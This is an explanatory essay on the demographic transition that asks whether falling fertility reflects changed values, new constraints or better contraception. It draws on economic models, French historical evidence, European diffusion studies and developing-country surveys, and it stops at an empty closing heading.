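# Fertility Preferences and the Demographic Transition as a Test Case for Endogenous Value Change

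## What changed, and what would count as a change in values

The demographic transition is a population's shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. It began in Europe around 1800 and has since reached virtually every country, though some are still partway through it. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the world's average birth rate at about five children per woman in 1950 and a little above two today. These averages are total fertility rates, meaning the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she had them at a given year's birth rate for each age. Where mortality is low, a generation replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1 rather than 2, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

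Where surveys go back far enough, the number of children people say they want has fallen along with the number they have. This could be one of the largest changes in human aims on record. Parents may instead have wanted much the same things throughout and found that fewer births now served those aims better. A third possibility is endogenous value change, meaning a change in values caused by conditions that people acting on earlier values helped to produce.

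### The transition in outline

In most countries deaths fell first, births followed decades later, and the population grew fast in between. (France, where births fell long before deaths, is the best-known exception.) Sweden, which has kept national statistics since 1749, shows the usual order most clearly. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, traces Swedish life expectancy from 32 years in 1800 to 52 in 1900 and 80 in 2000. A baby's risk of dying within a year fell from more than one in four in 1800 to below one in 300 two centuries later. The total fertility rate stayed around 4.5 until about 1880, some eighty years after deaths had begun to fall, then dropped by 1.7 children between 1900 and 1950 alone.

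Birth rates fell faster in countries where the decline started later. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, fitted the same pattern (a high plateau, a straight decline, a low plateau) to birth and death rates in 186 countries. They date the fall in births to 1884–1939 in Great Britain and 1956–2010 in Brazil; in Ethiopia it began in 1994 and has not finished. Among completed declines, those that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average, and those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. Counting only completed declines understates how long recent ones take, because the slower ones have not finished yet, but the speed-up also appears in the slopes of unfinished declines.

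Africa's total fertility rate is still 3.89, compared with 1.87 in Asia, 1.77 in Latin America and 1.41 in Europe, according to United Nations estimates tabulated in INED's *All countries*. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that global fertility has probably now fallen below replacement.

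Coale (1984), in *The Demographic Transition*, found total fertility rates of roughly four to six and a half in populations that had not yet begun the transition. Early marriage combined with the marital birth rates of seventeenth-century French Canadians would have produced a rate above ten. Late marriage in western Europe and long breastfeeding in much of Asia and Africa kept fertility down, but couples followed these customs regardless of how many children they had. Few seem to have stopped having children because they had reached a target number. Parish registers show that European women in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had their last child at about 40, which is also the average today in populations without contraception.

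So the new behaviour was to stop having children. This makes it hard to say what couples wanted before, because nobody interviewed them, and a couple who never thought of family size as something to choose may have had no definite wish about it that could later change.

### Asking people how many children they want

Direct evidence of how many children people want comes from interviews, most conducted since the mid-twentieth century. Interviewers may ask about ideal family size, either for people in general or for the respondent. They may also ask about fertility intentions, which are stated plans to have a child, often within a fixed period such as three years. Researchers also calculate wanted fertility, the fertility rate excluding births beyond the number women say they want.

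These measures can move separately. A woman may think three children ideal but plan on one because her flat has a single bedroom. If her ideal stays the same while her plans shrink, the flat is a more likely cause than a change in her values. But her stated ideal does not measure only her values either, since she may have been thinking of her actual rent when she gave it.

A more stubborn problem is that parents rarely call a living child unwanted. Take a woman who at twenty wanted three children and at forty has five. Asked at forty, she may well say five, and the calculation of wanted fertility then counts all her births as wanted. Vogl notes that answers given after births lean this way, and describes a remedy that the demographers John Casterline and Laila El-Zeini proposed in 2007: take what groups of women said in one survey and check the births before the next survey against it. That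 method turned up somewhat more unwanted births than the usual one, though desired and actual fertility still tracked each other closely. (How much of the fall in poorer countries came through changed wishes is still in dispute.)

If people adjust their stated family-size preferences to the number of children they already have, a fall in births from any cause, even a housing shortage, will lower those preferences too. A decline in both therefore doesn't show which caused the other.

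### Three explanations, and Becker's trade-off

If desired family size has really fallen, people may be pursuing the same aims under new constraints, they may have gained knowledge or control, or their aims may have changed. A constraint here is anything outside people's wishes that limits the choice or affects its cost, such as wages, housing or law. Casterline (2001), in *Diffusion Processes and Fertility Transition*, divides the research similarly, into work on adjustment to economic and social conditions, on the spread of birth control as a new practice, and on the spread of new ideas and values.

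The case for knowledge as a cause of the decline rests partly on an argument in Coale's account. In late nineteenth-century western Europe, births outside marriage fell alongside births within it. Unmarried couples had presumably always wanted to avoid pregnancy, so learning how to do so can explain their share of the decline, but a new desire to do so cannot. Better control can also lower the number of children people want, because couples who see no way to stop at two have little reason to aim for two.

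Economists have given most attention to constraints. From 1960 the Chicago economist Gary Becker treated children as something parents choose within a budget, and he and H. Gregg Lewis later worked out the trade-off between the number of children and the spending on each. In the version that Galor (2011), in *The Demographic Transition*, sets out, parents maximise

u = (1 − γ) ln c + γ (ln n + β ln h)

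where c is the family's own consumption, n the number of surviving children and h the skills of each child. The two taste parameters are γ, the weight on children as a whole, and β, the weight on each child's skills relative to the number of children. The solution is that n equals γ divided by the share of the family's resources that one child takes up. If each child comes to need more schooling, n falls, and neither γ nor β has moved.

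For example, a family with an income of 100 and a γ of 0.3 spends 30 on children. Food and clothing cost 5 per child. A child without schooling has skills of 1. Because β is 0.6, the parents in effect choose the number of children, n, and the skills of each child, h, that give the highest value of n × h^0.6. In the old economy, each unit spent on a child's schooling adds 1/3 to that child's skills. In the new economy, with its offices and machine shops, each unit adds 1.

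| Children | Schooling bought per child | Score, old economy | Score, new economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | **6.0** | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.4 | **8.8** |
| 2 | 10 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

The couple have the same tastes in both economies. In the old economy they want six children and no schooling for them. In the new one they want three, and they spend as much on each child's schooling as on its food and clothing.

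If the old economy stays as it was but β rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so that the parents care more about each child's skills, the best choice is again three children with 5 of schooling each. Census data could not distinguish this family from the other one. In Galor's own results, too, a stronger preference for educated children lowers the number of children, just as faster technical progress does. The two couples would behave differently if both faced the old economy, where the couple whose tastes never changed would want six children again and the couple whose tastes changed would still want three.

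Income does not appear in the solution for n, which is Galor's objection to Becker's original account, in which rising income itself brought births down. A higher wage lets parents afford more children but also raises the earnings they give up for every hour spent on them, and with tastes of this form the two effects cancel. For higher income to reduce births, the modeller has to assume tastes that favour fewer children as people grow richer. Hannusch and Yum (2026), in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, get a negative effect of wages by adding a term for subsistence consumption to the parents' utility. Tastes stay fixed there too, but the result depends heavily on the form the modeller chose for them. The timing of the decline is also evidence against the income explanation. Sweden and Norway had about 40 percent of England's income per head in 1870, and births began falling there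 in the same decade as in England.

### Can tastes always be held fixed?

Becker went further with George Stigler. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. Their reason was practical. Economists who conclude that tastes changed stop looking for an explanation, but if they rule that out, they have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and sometimes they find one.

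Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. They explained why people want more good music the more they hear, without assuming that exposure changes their taste. They supposed that listeners want "appreciation", which listeners produce from time and skill. Each hour of listening adds skill, so later hours yield more appreciation and its cost per unit drops. People then consume more of it, as they would of anything that got cheaper.

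The obvious objection to Stigler and Becker's account is that a stock of skill nobody measures can fit any behaviour. If a woman who grew up among small families wants two children, the same reasoning could attribute this to less "skill" at running a household of eight rather than to different tastes. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis cannot be proved directly, that they had partly restated unstable tastes in terms of household production, and that their hypothesis is in one sense trivial. They defended it on the grounds that explanations based on prices and incomes at least follow rules, such as people buying less of something when its price rises, while explanations based on changing tastes follow none. Galor makes a similar complaint about theories that rely on changing preferences, which he says nobody can refute because preferences are largely unobservable.

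Both complaints have merit, and more theory will not resolve them. It helps to have evidence from outside the model, such as an independently measured cost, or data from a place where the ideas reaching people changed while prices stayed the same.

It also helps to distinguish preferences, attitudes and values. A preference is a ranking of options, an attitude is a judgement about a particular thing, and a value is a general aim that guides many judgements. The music lover's ranking of a concert against a card game has changed even if some deeper aim has not. Likewise, parents can come to prefer two children to six while holding the same values as their grandparents.

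### Coale's preconditions

Ansley Coale, who ran Princeton's large study of the European decline, offered a way to combine these explanations. In 1973 he listed three preconditions for a fall in births within marriage. Family size must lie within "the calculus of conscious choice", couples must see some advantage in smaller families, and they must have effective means of preventing births. Vogl observes that economists have tended to take conscious choice for granted, assume that some means is usually available, and treat advantage as the main precondition.

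Coale meant all three to be necessary. Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft (2001), in *Ready, Willing, and Able*, turned this into a weakest-link model. Each person gets a score from 0 to 1 for being ready (having fewer children is advantageous), willing (limiting births is morally and religiously acceptable) and able (the means are available), and the lowest score decides the outcome. A woman who scores 0.9 for readiness, 0.8 for ability and 0.2 for willingness has an overall score of 0.2. More contraceptives would not raise it, but a change in what her church or her neighbours accept might raise it considerably.

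The event that triggers a fall in births may not be its only cause. Withdrawal is an old method, mentioned in the Old Testament, yet for centuries couples who could have known of it did not use it to stop at a chosen number of children. If births fall the year after a clinic opens, access to contraception was probably the last thing missing, but other things may have changed too.

### The three questions

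Each historical case in what follows ends with answers to the same three questions.

1. **Did the wish itself change?** The test is the one that separated the two couples above: whether people put back in the old conditions would still want the smaller family.
2. **Did conditions cause the change?** New ideas can also spread from one group to another by contact and imitation, at a pace of their own. Places where a school, a law or a television signal arrived at different dates offer the best chance of telling the two apart.
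3. **Did earlier values help produce those conditions?** When the boll weevil ruined cotton in the American South, households left farming and had fewer children. Nobody's values brought the beetle. Schools and vaccination programmes are another matter, because people built them on purpose.

Endogenous value change requires a yes to all three questions. The case of parents who care above all that their children survive and do well shows how such a change could happen, and how easily a change could fail to qualify. In 1880, the French writer Arsène Dumont described similar parents, who could not raise their own social standing and so put their ambition and money into the health and education of a few children.

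Suppose such parents support clean water, vaccination and schools. A couple who want three grown children need about six births if half of all children die, but only about three if nearly all survive. Births halve, though the couple still want three grown children. The evidence on medicine fits this. Research that Vogl reviews found that smallpox vaccination in Sweden lowered the number of children born and left the number who survived about the same.

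Schooling also lowers the number of surviving children that parents want. Coale describes farm children who fed the chickens and minded the younger ones, whereas a child in school costs money for years before earning any. Conditions caused this fall in the number wanted, and earlier values helped create those conditions. But the answer to the first question may still be no, because this is the couple in the table, whose tastes have not changed. The answer becomes yes only if the children of these small families grow up thinking two or three is the right number, and would still think so if schooling were free and child labour were profitable. Their grandparents need not have intended this change for it to count.

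Parents were not the only people who shaped the conditions. Galor points out that industrialists who needed skilled workers backed school reform, and that the growing value of skill also led to support for laws against child labour. Answering the third question therefore means finding out whose values shaped the conditions, and those people may not be the ones whose wishes later changed.

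## France and the spread of small families across Europe

*The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2026) reports that births began to fall in France more than a century earlier than in any other country. An earlier version (Blanc, 2023) dates the start to about 1760, roughly thirty years before the Revolution.

France was then a poor and mostly rural country. Its literacy rate in 1750 was half that of England and Wales, and its income per head did not reach England's 1750 level until 1850. About half of children died before age five, so better survival cannot explain why parents had fewer children. The schools and skilled jobs that, in Becker's model, lead parents to choose smaller families mostly came later. England was well ahead of France in literacy and industry, yet English women were still having almost six children each when the French average had dropped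 to three and a half.

Blanc attributes the decline in French fertility to secularization. As the Catholic Church lost its hold on ordinary people, couples began to practise withdrawal, which the Church condemned. Jean-Baptiste Moheau, a French writer on population, complained in 1778 that "nature gets cheated even in the villages".

### Counting births in family trees

France held no modern census until 1851. For earlier periods, demographers led by Louis Henry reconstructed families from parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials. This work was so slow that the resulting birth rates cover only 40 parishes. It also missed people who moved away.

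Blanc used geni.com, a website where people publish their family trees. Genealogists build the French trees largely from the same registers. Other researchers had already collected 86 million public profiles from the site, about 370,000 of them for people who were born, had their first child or died in France. Most amateur genealogists trace their direct ancestors and leave out those ancestors' siblings, which makes families look as if they had only one child. Blanc therefore kept only people with at least one ancestor in the previous four generations whose entry lists more than one child, which left 31,553 people.

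The average number of children per woman in these family trees fell from about 4.5 to 3.5 in less than forty years. Couples shortened the span between their first and last child but hardly changed the gap between births. This means they stopped having children earlier, which is the new behaviour that Coale identified.

Family trees compiled by descendants could mislead, because couples whose lines died out have no descendants to record them. Blanc compared the trees with censuses and other records and found correlations well above 90 percent. But for eighteenth-century births, the best check comes from England, where the trees closely match a series that historians built from more than 400 parishes. France has no such series, so the French figures for the decades that matter most depend partly on assuming that French trees are as reliable as English ones.

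### Wills and priests

Blanc used the historian Michel Vovelle's study of wills from Provence, in the south of France, to show that religion was losing influence at the same time. People of all classes left wills there, and in some places more than 80 percent of the population did. In the 1690s only 13 percent of wills opened in secular language. The rest opened with appeals to God, Christ, the Virgin Mary and the saints. By the eve of the Revolution more than 80 percent were secular. People also asked for fewer masses for their souls, left less money to the Church and ordered lighter funeral candles. The change was greater among the lower classes than among the elite.

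Wills from one region cannot explain differences across France, so Blanc needed a measure that covered the whole country. In July 1790 the revolutionary assembly passed a law that made priests civil servants and required them to swear loyalty to the state. Blanc took the share of priests in each district in 1791 who were "refractory", meaning they had refused the oath, as a sign of how religious local people were. This relied on the historian Timothy Tackett's argument that priests' choices reflected their parishioners' attitudes. The map of refusals closely resembles maps of church attendance from the 1960s.

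A priest might also have refused because he distrusted the new government. Blanc tried to account for this by controlling for how many conscripts later deserted in each area, and his result held.

He first compared *départements*, the administrative areas created during the Revolution. Where the share of refractory priests was ten percentage points higher, marital fertility took about ten years longer to fall below half that of the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that does not limit births. The date of this fall was less than half as strongly associated with subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work, and had almost no association with literacy or urbanization.

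The family trees made it possible to compare individuals. After 1760, someone born in a district where every priest refused the oath had about one more child than someone born where every priest swore it, a difference roughly equal to the national fall in fertility.

The oath came thirty years after births began to fall, so these districts might have differed all along. Blanc checked this by running the same comparison for 1680 to 1759 and found a gap of less than 0.2 of a child, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error is wide enough to allow an earlier gap nearly as large as the later one, but the widening of the gap after 1760 is itself statistically significant. Separate evidence comes from French Canada, whose seventeenth-century settlers were known for their high fertility. Most of them came from the regions around Paris, where most priests later swore the oath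 and families became small.

Blanc's most telling comparison uses 1,438 people whose parents had moved. He compared people who were born in the same district but whose parents came from different ones, so they all started life among the same priests, landlords and prices. Those whose parents came from places where every priest refused had about 0.75 more children than those whose parents came from places where none did. Something the parents brought with them must have mattered. It may have been belief, although parents also pass on property and practical knowledge, including how to avoid a pregnancy.

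### Fewer children wanted, or fewer scruples?

Blanc describes what parents passed on as "beliefs and preferences", which suggests that people came to want fewer children. But he also argues that before secularization couples had more children than they wanted, because the Church kept them from preventing births. In that case, the number they wanted stayed the same, and secularization only removed a moral limit on preventing births.

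The evidence for a moral limit comes from population density. The link between secularization and early decline was twice as strong in *départements* with well above average density. Couples on crowded land presumably had more reason to stop having children sooner, and did so once the Church's influence weakened. Secularization made less difference in emptier areas, as one would expect if people there had wanted large families anyway. The economist Romain Wacziarg similarly argues in an article in UCLA Anderson Review that economic motives take over when contraception no longer carries a social penalty.

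But the Church taught people to want children as well as to avoid withdrawal. In 1439 the pope decreed that the Church grows bodily through marriage, and after the Council of Trent in the sixteenth century the clergy put even more emphasis on having children as the purpose of marriage. The French writer Brantôme concluded that the greatest blessing God can send a marriage is a good lineage. Couples who believed this may have wanted every child they could have. If they stopped believing it, they could have come to want fewer children as they lost their scruples about withdrawal. The baptism registers would look the same whether couples wanted fewer children or had only lost their scruples.

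The moral limit may also have been a value in its own right. A priest who refuses absolution to couples who practise withdrawal is a constraint on them, whereas their own belief that withdrawal is a sin is an attitude, which rests on a more general aim of living as the Church teaches. People whose parents had moved were born in the same districts, under the same clergy, and still differed in how many children they had, so pressure from the local priest cannot be the whole explanation.

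Evidence from wills also fits a change in conviction, though Tackett warned that the apparent loss of faith may have been anger at the clergy. Many French people's values about religion and its authority probably changed in the eighteenth century, but nobody has shown that the number of children they wanted changed as well.

### Equal inheritance after the Revolution

In 1793 the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among all their children, daughters included. The social theorist Frédéric Le Play argued in 1875 that equal inheritance had contributed to France's low birth rate.

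In *Revolutionary Transition*, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026) tested Le Play's idea with a new map of local inheritance customs before the Revolution. They compared people who could still have children in 1793 with people who were already too old, in places where the law overturned local custom and in places where it changed nothing. They estimate that the reform reduced completed family size by half a child. The main reason they give is that parents wanted to avoid splitting up their land.

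Suppose a couple has twelve hectares, enough to support one family. Under the old custom in some regions, they could leave it all to one heir, however many children they had. Under the new law, four children would get three hectares each, and two would get six. A couple who care only that their heirs can live off the land now have a strong reason to stop at one or two. Their wishes have not changed, and if the government repealed the law, they would have no reason to keep their family small.

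The inheritance law cannot have started a decline that was already thirty years old, and Blanc credits it only with helping to sustain that decline. Inheritance may still have mattered earlier. Gay and colleagues found that the reform closed a fertility gap between regions with different inheritance customs, so in regions where parents already divided their property equally, couples were having fewer children before the Revolution. Because these customs were old, they cannot alone explain why births began to fall around 1760, but they could explain where couples had the most to gain from birth control once they were willing to use it.

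### Across the language border

Coale's Princeton project of the 1960s and 1970s collected marital birth rates for regions across Europe. Its researchers found that industry and income poorly predicted when birth rates began to fall. Regions that shared a language or culture tended to change together, and the shift to smaller families seemed to have spread outward from France.

The clearest example comes from Belgium. Ron Lesthaeghe, the demographer who later helped devise the "ready, willing and able" model, matched 70 French-speaking villages with neighbouring Dutch-speaking ones in similar economic circumstances. In 62 of the 70 pairs, births fell first in the French-speaking village, by an average of about twenty years. People seldom married across the language border.

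Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*, give similar pairs of cities, with nearly equal literacy and very different dates:

| City | Regional language | Literacy in 1880 | Births began to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liège | French | 59% | 1875 |
| Bruges | Dutch | 61% | 1905 |
| Barcelona | Catalan | 43% | 1865 |
| Bilbao | Basque | 46% | 1925 |

Economic historians, including Timothy Guinnane and John Brown, disputed the Princeton project's conclusions, partly because couples might have lowered births in ways other than stopping at a target number of children, such as longer breastfeeding. The project's dates could also miss early changes, because its researchers counted a decline as having begun only once a region's marital fertility had dropped by 10 percent. The average would fall by that much if one couple in five halved their births and the rest changed nothing, so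 a region could contain many couples who were limiting births, perhaps for economic reasons, before the project recorded a decline. Regional averages also mix towns with farming villages, which makes local economic causes harder to detect.

Spolaore and Wacziarg reanalyzed the project's data with more controls, tracing fertility from 1830 to 1970. They measured each region's cultural distance from France by how far its traditional language was from French. Regions with more education, lower infant mortality and more people living in towns had fewer births, as economists would expect. But births also fell earlier in regions culturally closer to France, and this association remained large after they controlled for traditional family structure, distance to coal deposits and linguistic distance from English.

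Language could stand for many things here, including trade, newspapers and intermarriage. Spolaore and Wacziarg argue that linguistic distance from French slowed the arrival of new information and attitudes, and did not reflect a lasting difference in what people wanted. Their evidence is that every population in their data eventually adopted small families, including those whose languages were furthest from French. They don't think ideas alone were enough. In their model, couples have fewer children only when children have become more costly or less useful and the norms about birth control have also changed. They also cite David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin, whose simple rational-choice model explained 38 percent of the variation in fertility across French regions and over time in the nineteenth century.

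Migrants helped spread the new norms. In *Cultural Remittances and Modern Fertility*, Melki, Rapoport and colleagues (2024) combined French censuses with citizenship records to estimate how many people moved to France from each of 445 European regions between 1850 and 1930. Births tended to fall in a region after it sent more migrants. Regions with one standard deviation more exposure to France later had marital fertility about 0.17 standard deviations lower. The effect was 0.64 in French-speaking regions and 0.10 in regions whose languages were most distant from French.

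Migrants also sent home money, which could have changed birth rates without any change in ideas. Where in France they lived helps separate the two explanations. Marital fertility in 1881 was three times as high in Finistère, in Brittany, as in Lot-et-Garonne in the south-west. Melki and colleagues found that births fell more in regions whose migrants had settled in low-fertility parts of France. Money alone would not produce that pattern unless migrants also earned more in those places. Migrants who became French citizens had families closer in size to those around them, though their family size still partly reflected the norms of their home region.

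Britain industrialized first but adopted small families late. In 1877 a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet on contraception, and newspapers covered the case widely. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon, whose 2023 study Melki and colleagues summarize, argue that the trial spread new information and norms among culturally British households in Britain and abroad, and that births fell as a result. Families overseas did not share England's wages or rents, which makes a common economic cause less likely. However, the trial publicized ways to prevent births while also making the subject respectable to discuss, so a fall in births after 1877 could have come from either the new information or the change in norms.

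Vogl concludes from the wider research that new ideas affected when births fell, but that they spread after economic conditions had changed people's incentives to have children. This fits most of Europe better than France, where births fell before mass schooling and industry. Crowded land may have given French couples a different economic reason to have fewer children, but the only evidence for this is the density pattern.

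### The three questions

It is unknown whether the first French couples to limit births wanted fewer children than earlier generations had. Their attitude to birth control almost certainly changed, and their view of the Church's authority probably did too, but couples may have wanted small families for generations. The inheritance law could have lowered births without changing their wishes. The best evidence that wishes changed comes from people who behaved differently under the same conditions, such as the children of parents who had moved within France and migrants who kept some of their home region's habits. Even in these cases, researchers had to infer wishes from births.

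Conditions caused part of the change. Inheritance law had a direct effect, and population density seems to have influenced where secularization led to fewer births. Outside France, contact with people who already had small families explains much of the timing of the decline. Europe is therefore a strong case of diffusion, but a weaker one of conditions changing values on their own.

Earlier values helped to produce at least one of these conditions, the equal division of property, which was a deliberate reform by revolutionaries committed to equality. Secularization is harder to trace, and Blanc calls its cause an open question. In Works in Progress' *France's baby bust* (2023), he notes that the regions that secularized most were those where militant Catholicism had been strongest in 1590, and suggests a backlash against a Church too close to absolute monarchy. If he is right, militant Catholics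 unintentionally contributed to France's later secularization.

Migration to France is a clearer example. France needed foreign workers in the nineteenth century largely because French couples had been having so few children. The resulting jobs drew people from higher-fertility regions, who took the French idea of a small family back home.

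## Surveys in Asia, Africa and Latin America since the 1970s

In much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, interviewers have asked people directly about their wishes for children, so researchers don't have to infer those wishes from births. Rossi and Valente (2026) recount in *Contraceptive access, fertility and well-being in lower income countries* that the American aid agency USAID launched the World Fertility Surveys, which later became the Demographic and Health Surveys. Since the 1970s, interviewers have repeatedly asked women in many of the same countries how many children they have, whether they want more and whether they use contraception.

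*Fertility transitions in the Global South* (Bongaarts, 2024) reports that women in these regions typically had six or seven children in the 1950s, and that in most countries outside sub-Saharan Africa they now have fewer than three. Demographers still disagree about how much of this decline happened because women wanted fewer children, and how much because they got better at avoiding births they already didn't want.

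Desired family size remains high in sub-Saharan Africa, averaging 5.0 children compared with 2.9 in other low- and middle-income countries, according to Church, Chettri and colleagues in *Traditional supports and contemporary disruptors of high fertility desires in sub-Saharan Africa*. In Burkina Faso, the total fertility rate fell from 6.7 in 1970 to 4.8 about fifty years later. Yet when Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues interviewed married women in its villages in 2018 for *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (2024), the women wanted six children on average, slightly more than the rural fertility rate of about 5.6 at the time. *The demand side of Africa's demographic transition* (2022), which uses 192 surveys from 66 countries, finds that the gap between Africa and other regions is widest among poorer households.

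Fertility preferences can also change quickly in Africa. Ibitoye, Casterline and Zhang (2022), in *Fertility Preferences and Contraceptive Change in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries*, found that the share of married Kenyan women who wanted no more children rose by about three percentage points a year between 1978 and 1989, compared with an average of 0.4 points a year across the countries they studied.

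### Wanted and unwanted births

In 1994 Lant Pritchett, an economist at the World Bank, argued that birth rates depend almost entirely on how many children people want. He compared 66 low-income countries and found that differences in desired family size could account statistically for 91 percent of the differences in fertility. He concluded that lowering birth rates would require changing how many children people want, because preventing unwanted births would achieve little.

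Many births can be unwanted even when the correlation is this strong. If women in every country had one child more than they wanted, desired and actual fertility would correlate perfectly across countries, even though every woman had an unwanted birth. Pritchett's data were roughly similar. Rossi and Valente point out that in most of his countries women had about one child more than they wanted, so one birth in every four or five was unwanted.

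Pritchett was also comparing different countries at one time, which is a weak guide to how any one country changed. Once enough surveys had accumulated, other researchers followed the same countries over time. Vogl reports that desired and actual fertility fell together within countries too, and that this relationship was about 90 percent as strong as the one between countries, though weaker in sub-Saharan Africa.

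A separate calculation shows how much of the decline in fertility came from a fall in wanted births. If a country's total fertility rate falls from 6 to 3 while its wanted fertility falls from 4.5 to 2.5, the fall in wanted births accounts for 67 percent of the decline. The rest is a fall in unwanted births from 1.5 to 0.5. Bongaarts cites three studies that made this calculation from survey data and found shares between 53 and 74 percent. These shares may be too high, because parents are reluctant to call a living child unwanted, so some of the earlier unwanted births are counted as wanted.

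### Explaining the rise in contraception

Ibitoye and colleagues gave a very different answer, but they were explaining contraceptive use, not the number of births. They sorted married and cohabiting women by whether they wanted another child and, where the survey asked, how soon. Contraceptive use can rise because more women want to avoid pregnancy, or because women who already wanted to avoid it become more likely to use contraception. The researchers separated these two effects by comparing surveys at least eight years apart in 59 countries.

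| Region | Want no more children (earlier survey → later survey) | Use modern contraception (earlier survey → later survey) |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southern Africa | 30% → 38% | 22% → 41% |
| Middle and West Africa | 13% → 20% | 4% → 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 52% → 56% | 41% → 57% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 45% → 54% | 27% → 46% |
| West Asia and North Africa | 40% → 48% | 25% → 40% |

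In every region, contraceptive use rose much more than the share of women who wanted to stop having children. Changed preferences explained only 7.5 percent of the average rise in modern contraceptive use, or 14.2 percent after adjusting for how many children each woman already had.

In India, the main exception, preferences explained more than 60 percent of the rise. Many Indian women marry early, have two or three children close together and are then sterilized. Casterline, El-Zeini and Ibitoye (2024), in *Assessing Trends in the Desire to Avoid Pregnancy*, note that the Demographic and Health Surveys assume that every woman sterilized for contraception wants no more children. Part of India's apparent change in preferences may therefore come from the spread of sterilization.

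### Why two questions give different answers

The number of children women call ideal has fallen in many countries where the share wanting no more has barely changed. This looks contradictory, but later marriage and longer gaps between births can produce it. Take a mother and daughter who each have children at a steady pace until they reach the number they want:

| | Mother | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
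| Children wanted | 5 | 3 |
| Age at marriage | 17 | 23 |
| Age at first birth | 18 | 24 |
| Years between births | 2.5 | 4 |
| Age on reaching the number wanted | 28 | 32 |
| Married years before 45 | 28 | 22 |
| Of those, years of wanting no more | 17 | 13 |
| Share of married years wanting no more | 61% | 59% |

When asked how many children they want, the mother says five and the daughter says three. When asked whether they want another child, their answers depend on when they are interviewed. In a survey of many such women, spread evenly across their married years, 61 percent of those like the mother and 59 percent of those like the daughter would say they wanted no more. Answers to this second question would barely change between generations, although desired family size had fallen by two children.

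The difference reappears if the interviewer compares women with the same number of children, because with three children the mother wants another and the daughter doesn't. Casterline and colleagues found this pattern in actual surveys. Changes in what women with a given number of children wanted would alone have raised the share wanting to stop by 2.7 percentage points per decade. But women also had fewer children when interviewed, which lowered the share by 2.0 points, so it rose by only 0.7 points. Outside sub-Saharan Africa, having fewer children had the larger effect, and the share wanting to stop fell slightly.

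Bongaarts makes this objection to the work of Ibitoye and colleagues, and also objects that their method treats women's wishes as independent of how fully women act on them. A woman who has all the children she wants by 25 could have another half dozen before menopause, so she has a strong reason to use contraception carefully. A woman who wants seven may never reach that number. Wanting a smaller family therefore makes women more likely to use contraception, but the method counts this as women acting more fully on unchanged wishes. Ibitoye and colleagues acknowledge that they group together all women who want no more children, however strongly they feel about it, so they would miss a mild preference becoming a strong one.

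Another common measure, demand for contraception, has the opposite bias. It counts every woman using contraception as wanting to avoid pregnancy, even if she says she wants a child soon. If more such women start using contraception, demand appears to rise although nobody's wishes have changed. Using this measure, Casterline and colleagues found that changed preferences explained 28 percent of the rise in contraceptive use, but only 3 percent when they relied mainly on whether women wanted another child. Neither percentage measures the fall in ideal family size.

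For births, the best available estimate is 53 to 74 percent. Bongaarts also prefers this range, though he thinks it may be slightly high because the underlying studies assume that women became better at avoiding unwanted births entirely because they wanted fewer children. Shifts in preferences also seem to matter more early in the transition. In *Fertility preferences and contraceptive change in developing countries*, Feyisetan and Casterline (1999) found that changed preferences explained little of the rise in contraception overall, but more in sub-Saharan Africa and in countries where the decline had only begun.

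The part of the fertility decline that did not come from wanting fewer children may still involve changed attitudes. Ibitoye and colleagues list reasons why women who want to avoid pregnancy may not use contraception, including fear of side effects, a husband's opposition and moral objections. A woman who drops her moral objection to contraception may have fewer children without wanting fewer than before, as some couples in eighteenth-century France may have done.

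### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

If women are having unwanted births because they cannot afford contraception, making it free should reduce births. Dupas and colleagues tested this in rural Burkina Faso with 14,545 households in 499 villages around 100 public health centres. Women at 50 randomly chosen centres received vouchers covering the full cost of contraception, while women at the other 50 received vouchers for 10 percent off. The vouchers lasted three years, from 2018 to 2021.

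The women were married, aged 17 to 35, and neither pregnant nor caring for a baby under six months. Cost seemed a plausible obstacle to using contraception. An implant, the most widely used method, cost about five dollars to insert, and half the rural population lived on 250 dollars a year or less. Two in five women said they could not afford contraception if they wanted it. Almost as many had an "unmet need", demographers' term for wanting to avoid or delay pregnancy but not using contraception.

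Offering women free contraception made almost no difference to births. In the comparison group, 62 percent of women gave birth during the three years. The figure was 1.7 percentage points lower among women offered free contraception, a difference that could be due to chance, and the results make a reduction of more than about four points unlikely. Contraceptive use did not rise, because the vouchers mostly went to women who would have used contraception anyway. Births did not fall significantly even among women who had an unmet need for contraception or had said they could not afford it.

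The researchers also tried to change what people believed. In some villages they held a public debate or showed a film about family size and contraception, then had the audience vote and announced the results. People on average thought about 20 in 100 children died before age five, roughly twice the true number, so the researchers gave some households the correct figure. If parents were having extra children in case some died, this might have led them to have fewer. But people's estimates of child mortality did not change, and neither did births. Almost 30 percent of the women had lost a child themselves, and that experience may have influenced them more than the figure did.

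Since 92 percent of the women wanted another child when the trial began, it mainly tested whether free contraception would make them wait longer to have one. It provides much less evidence about older women who already have all the children they want. Women in the comparison villages could also buy contraception, so the trial cannot show what would happen if contraception were unavailable.

Evidence from cuts in contraceptive supplies suggests that access can matter a great deal. Rossi and Valente describe a disruption in Ghana that reduced supply by 10 to 16 percent, after which births rose by 7 to 10 percent, mostly among poor women. They suggest that women who grow up with modern methods may never learn to use traditional ones well. Contraception may therefore be necessary to keep families small even where making it cheaper would not make them smaller.

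### Family planning as persuasion

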